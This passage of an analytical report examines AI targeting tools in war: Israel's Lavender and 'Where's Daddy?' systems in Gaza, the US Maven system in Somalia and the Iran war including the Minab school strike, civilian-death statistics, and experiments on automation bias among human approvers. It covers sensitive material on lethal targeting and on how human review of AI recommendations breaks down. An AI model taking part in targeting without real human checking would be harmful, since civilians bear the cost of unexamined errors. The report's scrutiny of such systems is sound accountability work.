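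The sample is also weaker evidence about the final list than it seems. Staff drew it from people already selected, so the 90% is best read as precision, but it measured affiliation with Hamas, which can be broader than membership of its military wing. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) gives pre-war American and Israeli estimates of 25,000 to 30,000 people for that wing. If 90% of 37,000 names were correct, Lavender had identified 33,300 militants, more than the wing's entire estimated membership. Islamic Jihad's members could make up the difference, or the estimates could have been low. It is also quite possible that precision fell below 90% once officers lowered the threshold for selection. The usual calculation that Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 people, 10% of 37,000, is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

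### From a name to a house

Israel's surveillance systems could link nearly everyone in Gaza to a family home. Officers copied names from Lavender's list into tracking programs, including "Where's Daddy?". These programs followed thousands of people at once and sent an alert when a man entered his house. A targeting officer then marked the house for bombing. One source said he had added about 1,200 names on his own initiative because the number of attacks was falling.

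Three officers said that the army used only unguided bombs against junior men, to save more expensive ones, and that the unguided bombs brought down the whole house. The strikes usually came at night, when families were home. According to UN figures, 6,120 of the people killed in the first month, more than half of the total, belonged to 1,340 families.

The limit on civilian deaths depended on the target's rank. One officer recalled that he could accept up to 20 civilian deaths for any junior militant. B. recalled that the limit was 15 in the first week, then fell to five, then rose again. For battalion and brigade commanders, the army on several occasions accepted more than 100. A source said that it accepted about 300 in the attack of 17 October 2023 that killed Ayman Nofal, who commanded Hamas's Central Gaza Brigade. Witnesses reported far fewer dead at the site than the number authorised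 (one recalled about 50 bodies on the first day).

For comparison, an American general who helped to run the air campaign against Islamic State said the limit on civilian deaths was typically zero for a low-level commander and would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden.

+972 Magazine reports that software miscounted the civilians in each household, and that on several occasions the military bombed a house without checking in real time whether the target was inside, and the target was not there.

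### The IDF's reply

The IDF rejects most of this. Its reply to the Guardian, quoted earlier, calls Lavender "simply a database" and not a list of confirmed operatives, and states that the IDF does not use an AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether somebody is one. Under IDF directives, analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definition and the army's additional restrictions.

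The IDF's longer account adds that neither Lavender nor the Gospel may be the sole basis for identifying a target, however accurate the tool is. The IDF says that the officers who identify targets are not the ones who decide to strike them, and that the tools make analysts better informed and less prone to error. It says it is "completely false" that the software selects targets autonomously or that the army uses it in breach of international law.

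The IDF says that commanders weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of each strike, and do not approve strikes by category. It says that it carries out no strike in which the expected harm would be excessive, and that it investigates exceptional incidents. It describes unguided bombs as standard weapons that its aircraft can release precisely, and says that a clear majority of the munitions it uses are guided. It "outright rejects" the claim that it had any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes. It also says that Hamas places fighters and weapons among civilians and uses civilians as human shields. The officers partly agreed with this claim about Hamas, but said that there was no military activity in many of the homes they helped to bomb.

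### How well the claims hold up

| Claim | Who supports it | The IDF's position |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 37,000 people marked | Four of the six officers | Denies that a kill list exists |
| About 20 seconds per target | One officer, B. | An analyst examines every target independently |
| 90% accuracy in a sample | Several officers | Gives no error rate in either document |
| 15 or 20 civilians per junior militant | Two officers | Commanders assess each strike individually |
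| "Where's Daddy?" | Several officers | Mentions it in neither document |
| From 50 targets a year to 100 a day | Kochavi, on the record | Its own former chief's figure |

The journalist Yuval Abraham gathered the six officers' accounts for +972 and Local Call, which shared them with the Guardian before publication, so the Guardian's article does not independently confirm the magazine's. The 20-second figure, probably the most quoted, comes from one man's description of a single stage of the work.

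Some of the testimony also conflicts, so the six accounts can't be treated as a single consistent record. One officer said the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after the first week or two. Yet the army reportedly approved the automatic use of Lavender's list only after about two weeks, and another source said the tracking programs took in everyone on the list some weeks after that. In 2023 an officer said the army knew exactly how many civilians an attack on any home would kill, while B. said officers could not really tell who was inside. Different units may have worked differently, and estimates that were good in September 2023 could be useless once families had fled.

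The IDF's denial that it tries to predict who is a terrorist is hard to reconcile with the February 2023 talk mentioned earlier about finding "new terrorists". In that talk, the head of AI at Unit 8200, which developed Lavender, said that if the unit knew only some members of a group, its data science could find the rest, according to The Guardian's *Intelligence Video raises doubt over IDF denial it finds targets using AI* (2024). However, he didn't name Lavender, and he insisted that people make the final decisions.

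The IDF has also changed how it describes the Gospel. In November 2023 it praised the system for using automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". It now says that its tools cannot generate targets on their own. Both statements can be true if an analyst approves each suggestion, but much depends on how long the analyst spends and what he looks at. Written procedures don't settle this, because an officer can comply with a rule requiring independent examination in 20 seconds or in two days. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, concluded that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the army's systems, but that the evidence pointed to a use of AI that favoured speed over accuracy.

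### A fault of the software or a permissive policy?

A strike on a home that kills ten civilians could have any of several causes. Lavender may have marked a man who was not a fighter. It may have correctly marked a fighter but linked him to a phone someone else had. The man may have left home after the tracking alert. The target file may have listed three civilians when there were ten. Or all the software may have worked, and an officer approved the strike expecting ten civilian deaths because the rules allowed it.

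An investigator couldn't tell from the number of dead which of these happened. They would need the man's score and the threshold that day, the phone data behind the alert, a log of what the analyst checked, the estimate of civilian deaths, and the limit on them at the time. The army would hold any such records.

One officer gave the example of a house with one militant and ten civilians. Suppose the army bombs 1,000 houses, each with one marked man and ten civilians, and 10% of the marked men are not militants. The strikes kill 900 militants and 10,100 civilians, including the 100 wrongly marked men. Perfect identification would have spared 100 houses and the 1,100 civilians in them, but 9,000 civilians would still have died. In this rough calculation, the decision to accept ten civilian deaths for one junior militant accounts for about eight times as many civilian deaths as the software's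 mistakes.

Israel loosened its rules for strikes about two weeks before Lavender's list was reportedly approved. The New York Times' *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* reports that at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, Israel's military leadership authorised mid-ranking officers to strike even the lowest-ranking fighters and to risk up to 20 civilian deaths in each strike. Over the next two weeks, Israeli bombing killed 1,903 children and about 1,000 women, according to a count cited by +972 Magazine. The IDF also classed half of the targets it bombed in the first five days as "power targets", mainly high-rises and public buildings, and choosing these does not involve scoring individuals.

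Armies commonly set a level of expected harm above which an officer must ask a superior. Below that level, the officer is still supposed to judge whether the harm would be excessive, so an upper limit of 20 does not necessarily allow an officer to kill 20 people in every strike. The IDF says its commanders make that judgement every time, but the six officers say nobody made it for strikes on junior militants.

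The software still mattered, because an army can't bomb the homes of thousands of junior militants without first identifying them, however permissive its rules. The policy required more names than analysts could have produced by hand, and according to the officers, Lavender supplied them. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, goes further and argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. Because this argument is partly about motive, the target files alone could not prove it. But it identifies a real danger, since a long list of individually coded targets can look carefully selected even when nobody has examined most of the entries.

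### What has changed since 2024

In 2025 the Guardian reported that the Israeli military was using phone calls collected through mass surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank to identify bombing targets. This use conflicted with the terms of service for Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, and Microsoft opened an inquiry. Its critics already included some of its own employees, who objected to its work for the military's Unit 8200. That September Microsoft ended the unit's access to Azure services, the clearest decision by a supplier so far. The decision shows that a supplier can withdraw storage and computing power from a particular military customer during a war, but it does not establish that Lavender or the Gospel ran on Azure.

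In 2026 the Israeli newspaper Haaretz obtained internal IDF documents about Server in the Sky, software that runs on board Hermes drones. It detects and classifies targets and decides whether to pass the information to commanders or troops. Haaretz reported that the army used it extensively in Gaza. Server in the Sky is separate from Lavender, so the documents don't resolve the dispute over the 37,000 names. They show that automated target detection in Gaza went beyond the three tools the officers described.

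Abraham also made a documentary on the subject, *Naza*, with Rachel Szor. It won a special jury prize at the Venice film festival in September 2026. In the film, soldiers who took part describe the army's methods, according to *Automatisierte Todeslisten*, an interview on the German news site netzpolitik.org with the legal scholar Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak. Woodcock and Rehak published an analysis of Lavender in June 2026 which found that its use systematically violates international law. The title of the interview's English version, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), reflects their view. Woodcock says Lavender gives each person a score from 1 to 100 and has an adjustable threshold, which matches what the officers said in 2024.

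TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu*, which summarizes an article by Ben Daniel, reports that by August 2026 the Israeli military had examined only about 150 cases from tens of thousands of strikes, and that no senior officer had faced trial. TRT, Turkey's state broadcaster, is a hostile source whose headline calls the Israeli army genocidal, so these figures need confirmation. The summary also says that the army recorded as a terrorist everyone who was killed after Lavender had marked them. If that is true, the army's casualty records would count Lavender's mistakes as successes, which matters for any future estimate of its accuracy.

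## What does the American record with Maven show about speed, accuracy and civilian deaths?

American officials speak more freely about Maven than Israel does about Lavender, but they mostly discuss its speed. Evidence on civilian deaths comes largely from journalists, Airwars and officials who described unpublished inquiries to reporters. It seldom shows what part the software played.

### How much faster is targeting with Maven?

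In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, the United States struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but does not explain how it calculated that figure. Maven may not have generated all of these targets. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates that day.

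The number of targets struck also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are in range and how long the attacker has had to prepare. A country that picks the date of its attack can build the first day's target list over months or years. Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* reports that the Trump administration put the total at 11,000 targets by 31 March. That averages a little over 320 a day after the first day, about a third of the first day's total, though the military presumably had the same software throughout.

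A more useful measure is how many people a force needs to do the same work. In the Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024, the army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with a targeting cell of roughly 20 people. According to an assessment that CSIS quotes without naming its author, this cell could match the one that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. The reduction in staff is impressive, even if the comparison is rough. But an exercise is easier than a war, and the quoted passage is about speed and gives no error rate for either cell.

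Other figures come from people with a stake in the programme. An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which ran part of it, told the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had made it another five times faster. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells Maven, said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 war took 50 to 100 people six months. He said that in the Iran war one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. His figures imply that the labour per target fell by a factor of more than 1,000, far more than the officials claim.

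Sankar's 50 to 100 planners and the 2,000 staff in the other comparison are both figures from the 2003 war. The two groups probably did different jobs, but the estimate of labour saved depends enormously on which one is used as the baseline. Maven very likely saves a great deal of labour, given how much time staff used to spend gathering data. But none of these figures separates the time Maven saves on gathering data from any time the military has cut from checking it.

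### How accurate is it?

Press reports in 2024 said that Maven recognised tanks correctly about 60% of the time in good weather and about 30% of the time in snow. In March 2026, Military Times repeated a figure of roughly 60% for objects and attributed it to Defense Department data. The first versions' detection accuracy in new terrain and uncertain conditions was lower, below 30% and at times below 10%, according to Manson's book *Project Maven*, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

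These figures are out of date. CSIS says Maven has improved dramatically since 2024 "by all accounts", but it gives no newer accuracy figure, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

It is also unclear whether the 60% is recall or precision. Low recall means missed tanks, which does not in itself endanger civilians, whereas low precision means that the objects labelled as tanks could include buses and tractors. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, described a recall problem to Military Times, saying that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged.

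Even a correct detection can lead to a mistaken strike. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance focused on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it, according to Shabibi, who draws on Manson's book.

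The three men in the vehicle were, by the survivor's account, on their way home from work at an olive press. Helicopters fired on the vehicle, killing Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. The survivor, Barakat, lost his right arm. The American military rejected his claim of harm. It opened a second review after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR but never released the results.

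If this account is right, the detector correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was to treat that vehicle as hostile. A more accurate detector would not have prevented this mistake, though a less accurate one might have, by missing the vehicle. Detection could also protect people, for example by showing a commander that a car is about to drive into a blast area. The outcome depends on what the commander assumes about an unknown vehicle and how much time there is to find out more.

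In the other individual case, an American airstrike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, in February 2024. Schuyler Moore, then the chief technology officer of U.S. Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, said at the time that the military had been using computer vision "to identify where there might be threats". In a late 2024 report, the military accepted that the strike had "more likely than not" killed two civilians, according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*. Airwars (2026), which investigated the case with The Independent, believes this was the first time the United States had officially accepted killing a civilian in an AI-assisted strike.

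The link to AI in this case rests on what officials said about that round of strikes in general. No published record shows what the software contributed to the strike that killed al-Rawi. When Airwars and The Independent asked, a military spokesperson replied that the armed forces have "no way of knowing" whether they used AI in a particular strike. If that is true, neither the military nor its critics can show whether Maven protects civilians or harms them.

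### The school in Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. In March, UN and Iranian officials put the death toll at 168 or more, including more than 100 children under 12. Democracy Now! reported over 170 deaths at the end of that month. A UN-backed fact-finding mission later reported 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). A Bloomberg report on the Pentagon's internal investigation gave a lower figure of 123, but this includes only children, so it is compatible with the mission's total.

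The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Amnesty International found from satellite images that a wall separating the two went up between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had a website and was active on social media, so anyone who looked could have found it.

Lawmakers demanded in July that the Pentagon release its investigation (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not published it by late October. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reported CNN's finding that the military had also delayed a related intelligence review. Public knowledge of the findings therefore comes from officials who spoke to reporters.

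Their accounts agree that the data was out of date. American databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guards facility, although satellite images showed a playground, sports markings and separate entrances. An intelligence analyst had noted some of the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Central Command then used the old information to create the strike coordinates.

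Officials also blamed the administration's order for an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to finalise targets, and the Pentagon's cuts to staff who work on protecting civilians. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which summarises the Bloomberg report, adds that some Central Command personnel relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir denied responsibility for the data and for spotting flaws in it, and said that nothing showed its software to be at fault.

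It is still unclear whether Maven proposed the school as a target. EconoTimes says Bloomberg reported that it did. The New Indian Express, drawing on Bloomberg and other sources, says only that the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack a school. Both statements could be true, because software can recommend a target without deciding to strike it. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that people made the final decisions about what to attack in Iran. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed this was true at Minab. Their statements do not explain how the school got onto the target list.

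Former military officials told the news site Semafor that "Humans — not AI — are to blame", because people had maintained the outdated data that went into Maven. This convincingly explains where the error began, since the same record could have led to a missile strike on the same coordinates before Maven existed. But it doesn't settle whether the software made the error less likely to be caught. Staff who believe that a program will catch contradictions have less reason to look for them, and they also have less time to do so on a day with more than 1,000 targets.

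To decide between these possibilities, investigators would need to know who or what nominated the site, which images Maven displayed, and whether anyone opened a recent one. Military Times reports that Maven also used Anthropic's Claude to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes. If the system drafted one for this site, the text would show what it had recorded about the building. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had helped identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified the target.

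### Somalia before and after Maven

Individual cases cannot show whether Maven makes civilian deaths more or less common overall. Shabibi's study for Airwars, published in November 2026 in partnership with The Intercept, compares Airwars' records for Somalia in the two years before and the two years after the United States introduced Maven there. According to Manson, that happened in December 2017, at Baledogle air base. The first three rows of the table give the study's figures as Bot Mutiny reports them, and the last row is calculated from them by division.

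| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the additional deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If the average strike had killed as many civilians as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. By that estimate, about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from more strikes and about 19 from deadlier ones.

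The increase in the share of strikes that harmed civilians may be due to chance. The share rose from about 9 of 64 strikes to at least 31 of 153. With numbers this small, a gap of that size would appear roughly a quarter of the time even if the risk had not changed.

The counts are also uncertain. Airwars relies heavily on local reports, and the study includes strikes attributed to the United States that the military may not have declared. The study's two minimums add up to 104 deaths in four years, while Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of 91 for all the years since 2007, counting only declared or likely American actions. The study's total is probably higher because it includes a wider class of reports.

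The official figures are much less plausible. The Intercept (2020) reported that U.S. Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of strikes and raids in Somalia, a woman and a child near El Buur in April 2018. Airwars estimated 71 to 139 deaths at that time. Africa Command's internal documents listed seven reports of harm in the first half of 2019 alone, involving at least 18 civilians.

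Even with perfect counts, the comparison could not show that Maven caused the change, because the rules for strikes had also changed. The New York Times reported on 30 March 2017 that President Trump had declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. According to The War Horse, Donald Bolduc, who commanded American special operations forces in Africa until June 2017, said the old standard had required more evidence before a strike, including informants, video and intercepts.

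The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter* quotes an American involved in the strikes, who called the checks before an attack "wickets". He said a target in Afghanistan normally had to pass five, but in Africa the requirements were weaker and "all over the place". The article also cites General Waldhauser's view that the looser rules let the military go after targets faster.

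Looser rules alone could produce more strikes and more deaths per strike. Maven could have made each strike somewhat safer, and the totals would still have risen if the new rules made strikes much more dangerous. Maven could equally have made strikes more dangerous. A change in the fighting, or in how many deaths local people reported, would also affect the result. It is not public which of the 153 later strikes used Maven, so the "after" column may include many that did not.

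Because the rules changed about eight months before Maven arrived, the "before" period mixes strikes under the old and new rules. A better comparison would divide the four years into three periods: old rules without Maven, new rules without Maven, and new rules with Maven. Comparing the last two would remove much of the effect of the rule change, although the middle period is short and would contain few strikes. An even better approach would be to compare Somalia with a similar conflict where the United States loosened its rules at the same time but did not introduce Maven.

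Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed, and writes in The Intercept that it is "nigh impossible" to establish the role of AI in a large enough sample of cases. His conclusion that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm is fair, but the data could not have shown whether it reduced or increased harm. The study is more valuable as a counterexample to the assumption that better sensors and faster analysis must lead to fewer civilian deaths. In Somalia, they coincided with a policy of striking more often, and reported deaths tripled.

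### Could such tools reduce civilian harm?

The best argument that systems like Maven could reduce civilian deaths comes from Minab. An American intelligence analyst had noticed that the site was changing, but the information never reached the targeting database. Maven's main purpose is to connect systems that don't share data. If it had included the analyst's notes, or compared the old label with recent images, it might have flagged the site before anybody fired. Bloomberg cites a source who says that after the attack came to light, Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind targets and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed.

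Software doesn't get tired, so it can repeat the same check on hundreds of files each time a new image arrives. It can also show civilians near a target while there is still time to choose a smaller weapon. If it gathers the data, analysts can spend more time on doubtful cases. The fair comparison is with what the military would have done without the software. A force that is going to attack anyway may kill more civilians if it works from paper maps and separate databases.

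The effect on civilian deaths depends on what the military does with the time it saves. Suppose a tool halves the average number of civilians killed per strike, but commanders use it to carry out three times as many strikes. Total civilian deaths then rise by 50%. More strikes can sometimes shorten a war, but defenders who make this argument have to show that they did so in the war in question.

The argument is also weaker if the software replaces the people who look for mistakes. The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War* reports that the Pentagon cut its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence from 40 staff to nine in early 2025, and that Central Command has one person left working on civilian harm. A defense official said that Maven offers a "better layer of protection" for civilians. That is hard to reconcile with the statement by Palantir, which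 supplies Maven, that it is not responsible for identifying faulty intelligence. If the military relies on Maven to find such faults, there may be nobody checking for them.

Testing the claim would require a record of every strike, including whether and at which steps staff used the software, how long they checked its output, which rules applied, and how many civilian deaths they expected. Independent investigators would then have to establish how many civilians died. The record should also include targets that staff rejected because of a warning from the software, since strikes it helped prevent would not appear in casualty counts.

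If the software cut the share of strikes that harm civilians from 20% to 15%, a study would need about 900 strikes with it and 900 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Airwars had 217 in total. The Iran war provided more than enough strikes, but few or none without Maven to compare them with. Testers could instead give the software old target files, including some for sites that turned out to be civilian, and count how many of those sites it flags. They would also have to count how many valid targets it flags, because a program that flagged every file would catch every mistake but be useless.

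The military already collects some of the necessary information. Congress requires a yearly review of civilian-harm allegations. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) reports that, in the review released in August 2026, the United States accepted that two strikes in Yemen had killed more than 140 civilians. The military could also list in the review which software staff had used in each strike.

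Other records are getting worse. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon scrapped a records database while developing an AI assistant to speed up its work on civilian harm. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates in 2025. Repeating the Somalia comparison for 2026 would therefore rely almost entirely on reports from the ground.

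## Does a person's approval amount to control over the choice of target?

Officials answer most worries about targeting software by saying that a person approves each strike. Israel says this about Gaza, and the head of U.S. Central Command has said it about Iran. President Trump told Time in April 2026 that he would not let AI make lethal decisions, according to Good Morning America (2026). Even if these assurances are all true, they don't show that the person who approved a strike would have noticed a wrong target. If an officer approves all 1,000 files he receives in a day, including the mistaken ones, he has authorised every attack, but the software has in effect chosen the targets.

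A reasonable test of control is whether the approver would have refused if the target had been wrong. That depends on what the approver knows, how much time they have to decide, and what happens to people who refuse.

### What would count as control

Article 36, a British group that works on weapons and the law, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. It wanted people to control individual attacks, and did not think designing the weapon or switching it on was enough. Under its proposal, the operator needs adequate information about the target area, the weapon's likely effects and why something has been suggested as a target. A person must also take a positive step to start the attack, and those who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the result.

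Article 36's demand for the reason behind a suggestion was about autonomous weapons, but it applies equally to decision-support software. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, compared the two kinds of system and concluded that both affect the human role in targeting decisions (SIPRI, 2025).

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave a fuller account in 2018, adapted from theories of free will and moral responsibility. They set two conditions, tracking and tracing, for a system that includes the staff and their procedures as well as the software. Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. A good reason not to attack, for example, should change how the system behaves. Tracing means that the outcome leads back to at least one person who understands what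 the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

Neither condition requires a person to approve every target. A defensive gun that fires only at incoming missiles over open water could meet both conditions without anyone approving each shot. A targeting cell could fail both even if an officer approves its targets.

The school in Minab shows how tracking can fail, because the targeting database kept the site's old label after the site had changed. The tracing condition is also hard to satisfy there. Some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old intelligence, and Palantir denied that this was its job, so it isn't clear that anyone both understood the weakness in the data and took responsibility for it. In Gaza, the officer known as B. said he listened for a man's voice before approving a junior militant as a target. His approval depended on the target's sex but would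 have been the same for a fighter and a civil defence worker.

Both conditions in the philosophers' account are matters of degree, but the account sets no minimum for how many wrong targets a reviewer has to catch or how well the responsible person must understand the software. A military lawyer would have to add those minimums before using the account to decide whether a particular procedure was good enough.

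The United States avoids the phrase. Its directive on autonomous weapons instead asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which allows the level to vary. This flexibility has some merit, since a crew with ten seconds to stop a missile cannot deliberate like a staff planning a bombing campaign. But the *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), sent to the armed services committees of Congress by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the directive's wording is undefined and asks that approvers have enough time and information for genuine judgment. The directive governs weapons, so it sets no direct standard for software that only recommends targets.

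Even this requirement may be weakening. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says that a Pentagon memo on AI from January 2026 "apparently" removed it. The removal is uncertain, because Americans for Responsible Innovation was still citing the directive's wording as current in June.

In a December 2024 comment to the United Nations, Russia called human control over AI-equipped weapons an important constraint and said the human decision-maker is responsible for the use of force. However, according to the Arms Control Association, it opposed putting the term "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not clearly define it. It rejected the terms "context-appropriate human control and judgement", "predictability" and "explainability" for the same reason.

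The term is vague, as Russia says, but the law of war already depends on vague terms. Proportionality forbids "excessive" civilian harm without setting a ratio, and states still regard the rule as binding. A definition can also be precise and not very useful. The 2012 American definition of a person "in the loop" requires "human operator selection and authorization to engage specific targets", which is fairly clear but sets no minimum for how much the operator must know.

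### What the experiments found

The wording would matter less if approvers reliably caught the software's mistakes. The main reason to doubt that they do is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It leads people to act on bad advice (errors of commission) or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning (errors of omission). People can also reject sound advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

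The largest experiment with a military task is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). It involved about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's, using a guide to its features. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they saw a partly obscured aircraft for seven or ten seconds.

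After answering, most participants received advice from a supposed teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The instructions described the teammate as either extensively tested and trained or still in training. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could then change their answer.

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Because the advice was random and there were only two possible answers, it should have contradicted them about half the time. If few people changed an answer that the advice supported, they changed their answers in nearly half of the cases where it contradicted them.

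The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among those with a moderate amount, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their competence. The other effects were small. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised switching by just under two percentage points, and the harder rounds raised it by about three and a half.

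Half of the advice was correct, so switching was not always a mistake. In a follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) looked at mistakes directly. In May 2025, they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the American army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure bias, they used only the easier rounds, where careful participants could check the advice against the picture.

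| | West Point cadets | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Same, as a share of rounds with wrong advice, adjusted | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The adjusted figures are the best to use, because nobody can follow wrong advice in a round where the advice is right. They account for differences in age, sex, practice scores, AI background and trust in AI. The 95% confidence intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

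The cause of the gap is less clear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may help, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. In their own analysis, people's scores for AI background did not predict who made these mistakes, which is a reason for caution. The cadets also differed from the public in ways the adjustment doesn't cover. They were students at a selective American academy who received course credit for taking part, and they did the task three years later, after ChatGPT's release.

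The last row of the table is easy to misread because it seems to include cadets who already had the right answer and so had nothing to change. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, about 524 rounds should have included AI advice. The table has 516, so it seems to cover nearly all of them, not just those where the AI disagreed with the cadet. Kahn and colleagues nevertheless describe the row as algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups were more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice.

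The AI's advice would have been correct in about 258 of the cadets' rounds. If the cadets' first answers were right as often as in practice (77%), they already agreed with the AI in about 199 of those rounds. That leaves about 59 rounds in which the AI could have corrected them, and they ignored it in about 30. The public got 52% right in practice, so by the same calculation they ignored the AI in about 304 of the 382 rounds in which it could have corrected them. On these figures, both groups often rejected sound corrections, but the cadets did so much less often. This is a rough correction because people may have done worse under time pressure than in practice.

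The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the teammate was described as well tested, whereas the public responded almost the same way to both descriptions. Kahn and colleagues regard this as good calibration. It may be, but the "extensively tested" teammate was wrong just as often as the other. The cadets were responding to a claim about testing, which in a real command would come from a supplier or a superior.

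Approvers in a war might do worse than the cadets for three reasons. The cadets gave their own answer before they saw the advice, while an approver usually starts from the software's suggestion. The cadets could check the picture against a guide, but nobody can tell from a phone record whether the phone's owner is a fighter. They also received no feedback after the practice rounds, so they never saw a long run of correct advice that could make them complacent. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varies. A more accurate targeting program could therefore make fewer mistakes while its reviewers miss a larger share of them.

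Approvers might also do better, because they have more training in the task than someone who has had five practice rounds, and they know that lives depend on the answer. No published experiment has tested this by giving serving targeting officers realistic files, some of them wrong, and recording which ones they approve.

Neither experiment tested errors of omission. These may matter more in targeting, because an approver who is shown a wrong target without a warning has no particular reason to look for a mistake.

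### How much time careful review would take

Review time is easier to calculate. If a force reviews N targets a day for m minutes each, and reviewers work 12-hour shifts, it needs N × m / 720 reviewers. For 1,000 targets a day, roughly the number the United States struck on the first day of the Iran war, the figures are:

| Time per target | Person-hours a day | Reviewers on 12-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
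| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1 |
| 3 minutes | 50 | 5 |
| 30 minutes | 500 | 42 |
| 2 hours | 2,000 | 167 |

The 20-second figure for Lavender comes from B. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that officers had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. The calculation gives some support to the second claim. Forty-two officers could have spent half an hour on each of the 37,000 names on Lavender's list in 37 days. That would have slowed the bombing in the first weeks of the war, but an army that had called up hundreds of thousands of reservists could easily have done it.

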